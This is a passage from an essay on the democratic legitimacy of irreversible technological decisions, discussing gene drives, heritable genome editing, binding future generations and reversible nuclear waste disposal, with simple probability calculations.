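A general election covers many issues, so a government that wins one can't be sure that voters support its policy on a particular technology. A referendum puts a single issue to voters, but it doesn't protect the losers if a bare majority can still make an irreversible choice. It also doesn't always favour caution. Hubig's *Konsens als Wert- und Wahrheitsgarant* quotes a notice about a poll taken after the Chernobyl accident, in which 57 per cent of West Germans supported the continued use of nuclear power and 34 per cent wanted to abandon it.

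In Austria, by contrast, a referendum in November 1978 stopped a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf from starting up. About 50.5 per cent voted against it. This narrow majority was less troubling than an equally narrow one in favour would have been, because the plant had produced no waste and a later majority could still have chosen to start it. Similarly, a referendum that can only block a release would let a bare majority refuse it but not authorize it.

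Delay can help the losers more than any of these if an election is held during it. Sweden changes its constitution by two identical votes in parliament with a general election in between. Under such a rule, opponents of a gene drive who lost the first vote could campaign, win the election and cancel the release before it happened. This restores most of the chance of reversal that the first step of the argument relies on, because the election comes while the decision can still be reversed. The rule also obstructs the majority less than a two-thirds threshold does, since 51 per cent can prevail if they keep their support. The drawback is the harm that occurs before the second vote, which might be several years away.

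Delay helps only if officials are willing to turn back. Germany's 2017 law on choosing a nuclear waste site sets out a "learning" procedure. It allows for correcting errors but does not explicitly provide for a return to earlier stages, a difficulty Smeddinck discusses.

Constitutional entrenchment limits majority rule the most. Amending Germany's Basic Law requires two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, and Article 79(3) puts certain principles beyond amendment. Simon wanted to put the use of weapons of mass destruction beyond a vote too, as slavery now is. An unamendable ban on gene drives would prevent irreversible effects, but it would also bind people not yet born, who could not revise it. If researchers later found a safe drive, even a unanimous parliament could not lawfully permit it. Letting a two-thirds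 vote lift the ban would avoid this problem, but would make it another supermajority rule.

### Deciding what counts as irreversible

All these remedies assume that someone can identify the irreversible decisions. Critics can object that every decision is irreversible in some respect, so a special rule would apply either to everything or to whatever its supporters dislike. Andrae replies that restoration only has to produce something equally valuable, not identical. His example is Stuttgart's listed railway station, which builders partly demolished for a new one. Nobody could bring back the original, but a faithful reconstruction could serve people almost as well. He also counts a cost as prohibitive only if it deters a whole society from a change it would otherwise prefer.

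This reply rules out most ordinary decisions, but people can disagree about what is equally valuable, as they can about Verbruggen's substitutes. If a simple majority settles the disagreement, the 60 per cent who want a release can first vote that it is reversible and then approve it.

Offe proposed that majorities should decide which subjects majority rule covers, how it works and where it stops. Such decisions would be fairest if made before anyone knew which side they would be on, but Vobruba notes that negotiators usually foresee how a procedure will affect them. In the talks on the Treaty of Nice, Spain insisted that any change to the rules of the EU's Cohesion Fund before 2007 should require unanimity. This gave it a veto with which to protect its advantages under the fund without openly defending them. New technologies may offer a better opportunity, because a parliament could set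 a rule for all self-spreading organisms before any company had one to sell, while few people yet knew whether they would gain or lose.

### Minorities that never win

The argument rests on losers having a chance to win next time, but some never do. A small linguistic minority may lose every vote on schools for a century, even though parliament could reverse each decision the next day. Reversibility is therefore not enough to make majority rule fair, though it still matters to everyone with a realistic chance of winning later. An irreversible decision can also make things worse for a permanent minority, because the majority cannot undo it even if it later changes its mind.

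Such minorities need other protection. Vobruba notes that democracies already withhold some questions from majority vote, such as a minority's right to use its own language, and he recommends giving members of a union a right to leave. Leaving would not protect a province from a gene drive, since the mosquitoes would cross the new border. The Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung's *Die Mehrheit entscheidet* describes arrangements in which ethnic, religious or linguistic groups share power and negotiate certain matters instead of voting on them. These arrangements depend on every group wanting an agreement. If each group can also block a decision, the system moves towards unanimity, which Vobruba says takes much effort to reach but little to enforce, because no one has been outvoted.

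## Must everyone affected consent?

Unlike the groups in a power-sharing arrangement, people across the border from a gene-drive release do not belong to the same state as those who carry it out. If they complain that they had no vote, they are usually relying on the all-affected principle, which would give them a say because the release affects their interests. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, quotes the Latin maxim behind it, that what touches all must be approved by all. He says the principle appeals to people today because those without a say are exposed to forces they can hardly control.

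The maxim can mean that everyone affected must have a say in the decision, though they may still lose, or that everyone must agree, which gives each person a veto. Fung and Gray, introducing a 2024 volume on the principle, treat it as a claim to influence, which fits the first meaning but is still a large demand.

### Who counts as affected

When a parliament votes on whether to release gene-drive mosquitoes, the result determines who is affected. If it approves the release, modified mosquitoes will cross the border, and people in neighbouring countries should have had a vote. If it rejects the release, none will cross, and the neighbours seem to have had no claim to one. Who should have been able to vote is therefore known only after the vote, even though the result may depend on who takes part.

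The political philosopher Robert Goodin described this difficulty in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. He proposes counting possible effects instead of actual ones, so the neighbours get a vote because a yes is possible, whatever the result. But the choice of options on the ballot also affects people. A parliament might ask only whether to release the drive at home, and leave out an offer to share it with a poorer country where malaria kills more people. That country's people lose something if nobody votes on the offer. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, therefore gives a vote to everyone whom "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda" would probably affect. Since a country could put almost anything on its agenda, everyone in the world would get a vote on everything.

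Goodin accepts this as an ideal, though he allows that it may be politically impossible in a system of sovereign states, and even undesirable while people's sympathies are so limited. The conclusion is strange for parking rules but much less so for solar geoengineering, where almost everyone could count as affected under either version of the principle.

One worry is that people with nothing at stake would outvote those with a great deal at stake. Goodin replies that including them does no harm, because people who vote on their interests will vote at random when they have none in the matter, and their votes will cancel out. Whether they cancel out well enough depends on how many people are affected. The lead that N random votes give one side has a standard deviation of √N, which is about 89,000 for 8 billion voters. If a decision affects a million people and they split 60 to 40, the majority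 leads by 200,000 votes and its choice wins about 99 per cent of the time. If the decision affects only a village of 1,000, the same split gives a lead of 200, and the outcome is close to a coin toss. Real outsiders might distort the result more than random voters would, since many people who will never encounter the mosquitoes have opinions about altering wild species.

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone whom a decision places under its authority. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, calls these two the front-runners, ahead of the affinity principle, which gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties. Goodin rejects the affinity principle because it takes existing groups as given. Under it, a community where only one person in a thousand could vote would be no less democratic than any other.

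Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, distinguishes versions of the principle that require a decision to bind people legally from versions that require it to coerce them. Neither version gives people in neighbouring countries much of a say. A law permitting a mosquito release binds laboratories and officials at home, but it requires nothing of a farmer across the border, even if the mosquitoes reach his fields within a year. Saying that the mosquitoes coerce him would stretch the word. Tourists, however, must obey the local road rules, so the principle would seem to give them a vote on those rules. The principle suits laws better than technologies, because a technology's effects do not depend on anyone's obedience.

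### Votes in proportion to stakes

Equal votes also look wrong when a decision could ruin one person and barely affect another. The philosopher Brighouse and the economist Fleurbaey propose that power should be proportional to stakes, and that strong feelings alone don't justify extra power. Under their proposal, equal votes are right in the special case where stakes are roughly equal, which they think it is reasonable to assume for major elections.

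Suppose votes are weighted by stake, and 1,000 villagers near a release each have 50 times as much at stake as each of 100,000 people in a distant city. The villagers would have 50,000 votes to the city's 100,000, and could block the release if just over a quarter of the city voted with them. They would have far more influence than under equal voting, but they could not block the release on their own.

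Somebody has to choose the number 50, and a farmer who fears for his land and a mother whose children might catch malaria would probably choose different numbers. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that avoids the measurement: everyone gets the same total voting power and decides how much of it to use on each decision. This has a drawback for irreversible decisions, because a villager who had already used his votes on schools would have none left for a choice that comes only once. It would also let a city-dweller with strong feelings and nothing at stake use all his votes on the mosquito decision.

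### The boundary problem

Voting cannot settle which of these rules to use, because a vote on who may vote needs an electorate, and choosing that electorate democratically would take another vote. If 60 million citizens vote to exclude 40 million neighbours, the neighbours can object that they had no say in that vote. Philosophers call this the boundary problem. Tännsjö quotes the political theorist Frederick Whelan's conclusion that democracy cannot decide who belongs to the deciding group, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*.

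Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds both leading principles unsatisfactory and argues that three questions need settling together: who belongs to the deciding body, where and to whom its decisions apply, and which issues it may take up. This suggests a more practical remedy than redrawing the electorate for every question. A country could keep its own voters but give up the power to authorize on its own an organism that will spread abroad. Its neighbours would then need a joint body to take over that power and would have to negotiate its membership, so this would reduce the boundary problem but not remove it.

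### What a veto for everyone would do

A patient who refuses an operation cannot be outvoted by the other patients on the ward. Applying this standard to a technology that reaches the whole world would mean asking everyone and accepting every refusal. If each of N people refuses independently with probability q, the chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − q)^N ≈ e^(−qN).

If each of the world's 8 billion people independently has a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, about 8,000 will refuse on average, and the chance that nobody does is e^(−8,000), which is effectively zero. A 50 per cent chance of unanimity would require each person's chance of refusing to be about one in 11.5 billion. Unanimity is unlikely even in much smaller groups. In a village of 500 where each person has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, everyone agrees less than 1 per cent of the time.

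Guerrero observes in *Power Inversion Democracy* that requiring everyone to agree risks leaving a group unable to do anything. Some opponents of irreversible technologies might welcome that, but the rule would also have stopped the eradication of smallpox, an irreversible change that affected everyone and that some people resisted. Like a supermajority rule, a unanimity rule favours inaction, but under unanimity a single person could impose inaction on everyone else.

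### Substitutes for universal consent

An alternative to getting everyone's actual consent is to ask what people would agree to if they were informed and reasonable. Suppose a gene drive cuts a villager's yearly risk of dying of malaria from 20 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 and adds a new risk of 1 in 10,000. Anyone who cared only about survival would accept. The argument has some force where everyone gains by a standard they all share, but much less for a farmer who lives above the malaria zone and bears only the new risk, or for a villager who thinks it wrong to alter a wild species. Insisting that this villager would agree if she were reasonable assumes that her objection is unreasonable, which is the point in dispute. Simmons's objection to hypothetical consent also remains, since agreement that nobody gave can at most show that a project is justified.

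Governments could instead consent for their citizens, which would reduce the number of possible vetoes from billions to about two hundred. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, all would agree about 14 per cent of the time. Unanimity is difficult but possible, and every member has ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. But this is authorization by governments rather than consent by everyone affected. A citizen who voted against the government has not consented, and a dictator's signature is little evidence of what the population wants. A poor government might also trade its agreement for aid while a remote province bears the risk.

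Compensation can turn some refusals into real agreement, but some objectors will not accept any amount. A veto also gives each person a reason to hold out for more money. If a project would produce a surplus of $800 million, 8,000 objectors asking for $100,000 each would use up all of it. Paying people without asking for their consent avoids the hold-outs, but then the developer sets the price of a risk that others bear.

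The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson does not require universal consent, but he holds that risks must be justified to each person who bears them. In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), he argued that the medical standard of informed consent does not transfer to decisions about groups. Planners cannot identify everyone affected with enough certainty or realistically give each person a veto. Consent also comes too late, because people who can only accept or reject a finished plan have had no part in shaping it.

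Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) begins with a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others. An absolute right would make ordinary life impossible, since even careful drivers endanger pedestrians. Hansson therefore accepts exposing a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each gains from being allowed to drive.

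Hansson's test requires more than total benefits that outweigh total harms. A release that saved thousands of lives in one country and only endangered crops in the next would fail it, unless the second country gained something from the wider arrangement. But exchanges of risk stay fair partly because people can adjust them. Pedestrians can campaign for lower speed limits if traffic rules favour drivers, but farmers harmed by a gene drive can ask only for money or help. Someone also has to judge whether the system is fair, and the test does not establish a body to do so, although it gives such a body a good question to ask.

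### Edited embryos and "broad societal consensus"

Scientists have set a condition for heritable genome editing that is almost as demanding as universal consent. The technique alters the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that the child can pass the change on. In 2015 researchers in Guangzhou reported editing human embryos that could not develop into babies, and in December academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called any clinical use irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy questions and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

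One of its reasons was that genetic changes would be difficult to remove from the human population, and another was that they would not stay within one country. A single edit has less reach than this suggests, because without a gene drive, an edited gene normally passes to about half of a carrier's children. One edited child therefore changes little for anyone outside the family. The claim that editing affects everybody depends on something like Goodin's wider version of the principle, which counts what the practice could lead to, such as genetic advantages for people who can pay.

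The statement did not explain how to recognise a consensus. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, who had signed it as an organizer, admitted that she had no complete answer. Baylis (2017), in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*, looked to communities that decide without counting votes. In a Navajo practice she cites, people discuss an issue until they all agree or opponents no longer think it worthwhile to press their view. Quakers look for a shared direction that not every member has to endorse fully. Under such rules, dissenters can delay a decision and then let it stand. This may work well among people who meet regularly and expect to keep living together, but among 8 billion people, a person's silence could mean either that they have stopped objecting or that they have never heard of the proposal.

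In February 2017, a report by the American academies concluded that trials of heritable editing should be permitted for compelling reasons under strict oversight. Baylis complained that this changed the question for the public from whether to edit the germline at all to whether editing should extend beyond treatment to enhancement.

### After the births in China

In November 2018, as a second summit was opening in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called the procedure irresponsible and criticised its medical justification, study design and secrecy. Yet it also said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Its criteria included "attention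 to societal effects" but not societal consensus, and it expected public acceptability to differ between jurisdictions. He Jiankui later received a three-year prison sentence and a fine of 3 million yuan for illegal medical practice, according to Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing*. This punishment under national law came after the births, and no one was responsible under the consensus condition for stopping him.

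Eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries tried to repair this a few months later. Lander, Baylis and colleagues (2019), in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, proposed that governments pledge to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. A country could then permit a particular use if it

- gave public notice, perhaps two years ahead, and discussed the proposal internationally;
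- found the use justified after a transparent evaluation;
- established that there was broad societal consensus "in the nation".

Lander and colleagues left national authorities to judge whether there was consensus, by which they meant neither unanimity nor a simple majority. Other countries would be heard but could not veto a decision on an issue that the group thought would "ultimately affect the entire species". This plan is much more workable than requiring a worldwide consensus. Its weakness is that a government eager to approve a use would also decide whether its own people agreed.

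Carolyn Riley Chapman, a bioethicist then at New York University, doubted that even a national consensus was possible. In The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don't Expect 'Broad Societal Consensus'*, she pointed to disagreements about the moral status of embryos and about which diseases are serious enough to justify gene editing. Alta Charo, a lawyer who helped lead the 2017 report, called a global consensus impossible and asked whether it would mean a majority, a poll or a vote.

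Baylis replied to Chapman with two precedents, the rule against growing embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days and the prohibition on cloning people. These only partly support her case. Lander and colleagues note that an attempt at a binding international convention against human cloning failed, partly because countries disagreed about cloning for medical treatment. The International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed the 14-day rule in its 2021 guidelines. Baylis grants that any consensus is fragile and open to renegotiation. This is awkward for heritable changes, because the edited genes could remain after the consensus dissolved.

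She also pointed out that many critics had accused He Jiankui of violating an international consensus, which seemed to show that one was attainable. But *Human Genome Editing* (2019), her essay in Issues in Science and Technology, found that the critics meant different things by "consensus". Some meant the law. Of 39 countries in a 2014 survey, 25 had legal bans and four had bans in guidelines. Others meant agreement among scientists, which was already incomplete. In 2015, without waiting for the rest of the world, the British Parliament had legalised mitochondrial donation, which gives a child some DNA from a third person and can make a heritable change. Agreement that He's experiment was wrong does not settle when editing would be acceptable.

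### The condition since 2023

The third summit, in London, again found heritable editing unacceptable "at this time". The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) noted that societal discussion had not concluded, but its minimum conditions for allowing such editing were reasonable safety and efficacy, rigorous oversight, and legal approval, which a parliament could give by a bare majority.

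In May 2025, three organizations representing scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing, to last ten years. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) gave the lack of a global ethical consensus as one reason. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) quoted its chief executive, Tim Hunt, who said the question was "not just for scientists". The three repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), but they did not include public agreement among the conditions for lifting the moratorium, which were robust governance, a compelling medical justification and evidence of safety over several generations. One of the three, the American Society of Gene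 & Cell Therapy, had earlier supported a binding moratorium until a range of stakeholders reached a societal consensus, in its statement *Clinical Germline Gene Editing*.

Smith and Hunt (2026) revived the condition in August with *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, which called for a moratorium until governance frameworks exist and society reaches a consensus. Unlike a ten-year moratorium, which ends on schedule even if nobody has agreed, one that waits for consensus may never end. An endless moratorium would fall hardest on the very few couples whose embryos would all inherit a serious disease.

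None of these calls is binding. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the 2025 statement has no legal force. In October 2026, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued in the medical journal *JAMA* for international oversight. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) describes their argument as a call for enforceable rules.

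*Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026) reports that two other bioethicists, Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan, argue that emerging molecular methods for reversing edits undermine the case for prohibition. If such methods worked, permanence would be a weaker reason for demanding a consensus. A descendant would still have to know about the edit and be able to get the treatment to reverse it.

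South Africa has begun to consult its public before deciding whether to permit heritable genome editing. In 2025 its research ethics council withdrew a section on the practice from its 2024 guidelines after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes a meeting in Pretoria that October, which opened a wider consultation but reached no decision. No country's law explicitly permits the practice. At the meeting, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar proposed treating it as part of constitutionally protected reproductive autonomy, so that the state would have to justify any restriction. Parents would then need no consensus. His position is more persuasive for a couple trying to spare their child a rare disease than for enhancements that many families might feel pressed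 to copy.

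## May one generation bind those that follow?

Even a worldwide consensus on editing embryos would leave out everyone born after it, including some who would carry the edited genes. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He answered that it has none, because the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its produce but may not use it up. He had raised what legal scholars call the dead-hand problem, the question of why people who have died should still govern the living.

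Jefferson calculated how long a generation's authority lasts. He imagined a society with the same number of births every year, whose members die at the ages given in a French mortality table. Half of the people over 21 on any given day would be dead 18 years and 8 months later. After about 19 years, most of the adults who could have made a decision are dead, so Jefferson concluded that every debt, law and constitution expires then. The term would be longer today. If everyone in his imagined society died at exactly 81, adults' ages would be spread evenly between 21 and 81, and half of them would be dead after 30 years.

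Jefferson thought laws should expire rather than stand until successors repeal them, because factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal. Neither expiry nor repeal, however, would remove a gene drive from the mosquitoes. Under a usufruct, the living may use what they inherit but may not use it up, which suggests a better limit for irreversible decisions.

In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison doubted that Jefferson's doctrine fitted human affairs. He argued that if all laws expired together, so would most property rights, and people would fight over what should replace them. He also thought the living owe something for the improvements they inherit, and that some debts, such as the cost of repelling an invasion, benefit the unborn. His test was whether the burdens the dead pass on exceed the benefits. He thought people tacitly assent to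 old laws if nobody objects.

Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, published in November 1790, described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Burke also cited the Parliament that had submitted to William and Mary a century earlier on behalf of its "posterities, for EVER". Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no parliament could have the right to bind posterity forever, and called governing from beyond the grave the most insolent of tyrannies. He still thought old laws remained in force, because when the living leave a law in place, "the non-repealing passes for consent".

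Paine and Madison both inferred consent from people's failure to change a law. The inference is doubtful even for ordinary laws, given the obstacles Jefferson listed, and it fails for irreversible effects. If people in 2100 leave a gene drive alone, they may approve of it or be unable to remove it. Madison's test of benefits and burdens works better for such effects. A drive that ended malaria might resemble a debt incurred to repel an invasion, except that later people could renegotiate a debt they thought unfair.

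### Self-binding and binding others

Defenders of lasting constitutions often appeal to precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices for a good reason. *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (Holmes, 1988) asks how a constitution that pre-empts later consent can be compatible with the consent of the governed. According to *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis), part of Holmes's answer is that people cannot decide anything together while the method of deciding is in dispute. Founders who make the method hard to change therefore help later generations cooperate. This defence does not cover a gene drive, because a gene drive sets up no method of deciding.

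The political theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses, tied to the mast, the standard model of precommitment. Kis argues that the ropes are compatible with Ulysses' freedom because he is calm when he gives the order and expects to be irrational later, and because his crew carry out exact instructions instead of using their own judgment. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that constitutions lack both features, since a later majority can disagree with the founders without being irrational, and judges have to interpret abstract principles. He adds that a short delay would be enough to protect a country from a passing panic. Kis replies that people can have good reasons to bind themselves without expecting to become irrational, for example if one procedure is more likely than another to produce correct decisions.

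In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that political actors try to bind other people, never themselves. Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. A generation that binds its successors is clearly binding others, because the successors did not choose the constraints and cannot order anyone to remove them.

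Ulysses bound himself because he expected his judgment to get worse, but later generations usually understand a new technology better than the generation that introduced it. People who release a gene drive, for example, know less about its effects than their grandchildren will, so they would be binding a better informed generation. A temporary ban is easier to defend as precommitment, because it can protect a country against a rash decision and still leave later generations free to lift it.

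### Legal power without real choice

Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, doubts that the dead rule anyone. He argues that ruling requires both making rules and enforcing them. A state can make a rule for its citizens abroad and punish offenders when they come home, but a generation cannot punish people born after it has died. If Armenia passed a law now requiring a special commemoration in 2215, Armenians living then could abolish the duty or ignore it. Today's parliament would have made a rule for them, but it would not rule them.

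Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) disagree, arguing that the dead can rule through intermediaries if they meant to guide later conduct and if later officials accept the inherited rules as reasons for action and can enforce them. For example, a judge might apply an old constitution because its founders adopted it. Gene-drive mosquitoes, by contrast, spread whether or not any official respects the decision to release them.

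The all-subjected principle fits such acts as badly across time as it does across borders. Gosseries points out that destroying an island keeps people off it much more certainly than a law against landing there, yet only the law subjects anyone to a rule. He concludes that people alive now can lock later people in or, by causing human extinction, prevent them from existing. Effects this large would call for giving future people a say, but that is impossible.

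His earlier chapter, *Generational Sovereignty* (2016), distinguishes effective sovereignty, roughly having real choices, from jurisdictional sovereignty, roughly having legal authority. Revisability protects only the legal authority. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on a similar distinction in March 2021, when it found that the emissions allowed until 2030 would substantially narrow the options for cutting emissions afterwards, and so endanger people's freedom. Because the complainants were already alive, the court did not have to decide whether the unborn have rights.

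In *Sovereignty across living generations* (2025), Gosseries accepts that each generation has a duty to leave its successors working institutions, but denies that the successors must treat them as binding. The philosopher Alessandro Ferrara worries that six generations in a row might each overhaul the constitution. Gosseries replies that this could be costly and disruptive without being illegitimate. In *Whose Constitution?* (2019), Tremmel likewise finds very rigid constitutions incompatible with justice between generations. Fourteen American states ask voters at regular intervals whether to call a constitutional convention, which is a mild version of Jefferson's proposal.

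### Trustees of the democratic process

Future people cannot vote on today's decisions, but someone might still protect their ability to vote later. Thompson (2010) argues in *Representing Future Generations* that democracies favour the present because voters are impatient, officials serve short terms and the unborn have no voice. He proposes that the living act as trustees of the democratic process, so that later citizens keep competent control over their collective decisions. The minimum standard adapts Locke's rule that anyone who takes land should leave "enough, and as good" for others. A stricter version would require each generation to increase its successors' control as far as it can without reducing its own.

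Thompson limits the trust to democracy because nobody knows much about what people will want in two hundred years. They may not care about national parks, but they will need some way of deciding whether to have them. He also thinks we can safely assume they won't want foul air or chronic disease.

Every policy changes what later people can choose, so a ban on such changes would forbid government altogether. Building a railway affects where towns grow, and so does not building one. Thompson's standard avoids this problem by protecting the capacity to decide instead of every option. But it permits a great deal. It would allow a gene drive to eliminate a mosquito species, or elephants to go extinct, as long as parliament, the courts and the press stayed as they were. People who object to such losses need a further argument from justice or the value of nature. The standard is much more demanding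 for a technology that could let a small group hold power permanently.

Some irreversible acts also give later generations more choices. The eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared in 1980, took away nothing that a reasonable person would want back and spared later governments the cost of routine vaccination. Two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still hold the virus. Destroying those stocks would permanently end some research, while keeping them risks an accident or theft. A rule of preserving as many options as possible would favour keeping the virus, even though later generations hardly need the option to release smallpox.

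Later people may owe their existence to the decision. A large change in energy policy affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After two centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have been born under the alternative policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off, however much it depleted the earth. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

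Thompson answers that trustees owe a working democracy to whoever turns out to live in it, much as a school has to be safe for whichever children enrol. This explains the duty better than it explains who can complain if the trustees fail. But people can have a complaint without being worse off. A woman whose parents met only because both were slaves owes her life to slavery, and can still object to being a slave. People born under a permanent dictatorship could similarly object to having no say, even if they would not exist without it.

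### The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers who write about humanity's long-term future, propose a much more ambitious way of keeping choices open. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level and then enter a "long reflection", in which people would work out what kind of future is best before taking any irrevocable step towards one. Ordinary life would continue, and many people might take little interest in the debate. MacAskill supports the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but treats a full long reflection as an ideal the world is unlikely to reach.

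The proposal extends the argument for option value from one technology to civilization as a whole. If today's moral beliefs are as mistaken as many were in 1700, making them permanent would be a terrible error. Waiting would help only if reflection improved those beliefs, but centuries of debate could produce conformity or propaganda.

Someone would also have to stop impatient countries and companies from acting first. In a 2021 essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that small changes add up to irreversible ones, so an authority that prevented irreversible change would have to control a great deal. Such an authority might be hard to remove. People born during the reflection would live under restrictions they never accepted, and their rulers could extend those restrictions by saying the reflection was unfinished. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox": preventing a permanent choice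 of values may require making some institutions permanent.

One could apply Jefferson's remedy and let each generation decide whether to continue. Suppose that the pause needs renewal every 19 years and that each renewal has a 95 per cent chance of passing. The chance that it survives 20 renewals, or about four centuries, is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

A revisable pause will therefore probably end early, and a single lapse could let someone take an irreversible step. Automatic renewal would make the pause more likely to last by taking the decision away from the living. A more modest version, in which countries delay particular technologies and can end the delay, is easier to justify but protects much less.

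### Nuclear waste that people can retrieve

France has had to decide how long the disposal of its most dangerous nuclear waste should remain reversible. The planned repository, Cigéo, would hold the waste about 500 metres down in clay near the village of Bure. A 2006 law requires disposal to stay reversible for at least 100 years. A 2016 law defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages or to reassess and change earlier choices. Reversibility includes being able to retrieve waste packages. The national waste agency, Andra, applied for permission to build in January 2023.

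| Stage | What later people can do | What they have to maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the repository | Stop, redesign or retrieve packages | Shafts, tunnels, ventilation and lifting equipment |
| Sealing parts of it | Retrieve packages after removing the seals | The parts still open |
| After final closure | Mine the waste out again, at great cost | Records and monitoring, if they want them |

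If chemists in 2090 found a good way to reuse or destroy the waste, engineers could still bring it back to the surface. They would need money and trained staff, and the retrieval would expose workers to radiation. The law lets later generations reverse the decision but leaves them most of the work.

Safety is the main argument for closing the repository sooner. Engineers choose deep burial because clay can contain the waste after everyone has stopped looking after it, whereas open tunnels need constant maintenance. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a war or collapse that leaves the repository open and abandoned, the risk is about 10 per cent over 100 years and 26 per cent over 300. Nobody knows the real figure, but each extra year of reversibility adds to the risk.

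A legal promise of reversibility can also fail. StocaMine, a store for toxic industrial waste in an old mine in Alsace, opened in 1999 on the condition that the waste could be removed. A fire stopped deliveries in 2002. Workers later removed some of the most toxic waste, but the mine was slowly closing in on the rest, and the government decided to seal in about 42,000 tonnes.

At Cigéo, only parliament can authorize final closure. The people alive at that time will have a real decision to make, but they will be the last who do. The reversible period of a hundred years covers about four generations, while waste that stays dangerous for 100,000 years affects about 4,000. Opponents argued before France's Constitutional Council that the law did not protect people born after the reversible period. In October 2023 the Council held that legislators must preserve later generations' freedom of choice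 when laws risk serious and lasting harm to the environment, but it upheld the law.

The ruling is defensible because leaving the waste on the surface would also bind later generations. Each would have to guard it, including any that had become too poor or disorganised to do so. Closure takes away most of their choice but also frees them from that duty. Keeping the repository reversible for a limited period makes sense while people are still learning how it behaves. Once they are learning little, the case for keeping it open weakens, and the risk of abandonment keeps growing.

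### Commissioners for future generations

Several countries have appointed officials to speak for people not yet born. From 2001 to 2006, an Israeli commissioner could demand information from ministries and ask for time to comment on bills. Hungary's first commissioner, elected in 2008, could investigate complaints and intervene in court cases. A 2015 law created the Welsh commissioner, who reviews how public bodies plan for the long term. A body that rejects the commissioner's recommendations must publish its reasons. The commissioner campaigned against a planned motorway near Newport, but it was the first minister who decided to cancel it in 2019.

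Thompson would give trustees somewhat more power. They could temporarily stop an act that seriously threatened later citizens' democratic capacities, and an independent court would then review the challenge. They could also require governments to justify such effects in "posterity impact statements". He rejects reserving seats in parliament for representatives of the future, partly because the number of seats would be arbitrary and the supposed constituents could not hold their representatives to account.

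None of these offices can authorize an irreversible decision on behalf of the unborn, who can neither instruct a commissioner nor dismiss one. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, argues that representatives whom nobody has authorized can sometimes still be legitimate by democratic standards. That may entitle a commissioner to speak for future people, but a right to accept a permanent risk on their behalf is a much larger claim. A commissioner's approval should not count as future people's permission for a gene drive, though an objection can reasonably delay one while living people reconsider.

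Present majorities can also get rid of these offices. Israel let its commission lapse after one term, and in 2012 Hungary folded its commissioner's post into the general ombudsman's office with weaker powers. A parliament could protect such an office by writing it into the constitution. But as *Constitutions and Future Generations* points out, the more a country relies on rigid constitutional guarantees to protect later generations, the more it threatens their sovereignty.

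## Can expert caution replace public authorization?

Future people cannot authorize an irreversible decision, and most living people never get the chance. Specialists who understand a danger might still protect both groups by refusing to create it. Biologists have tried this at least twice. Physicists on the atomic bomb project identified a possible danger to everyone, satisfied themselves that it was not real, and went ahead.

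### Igniting the atmosphere

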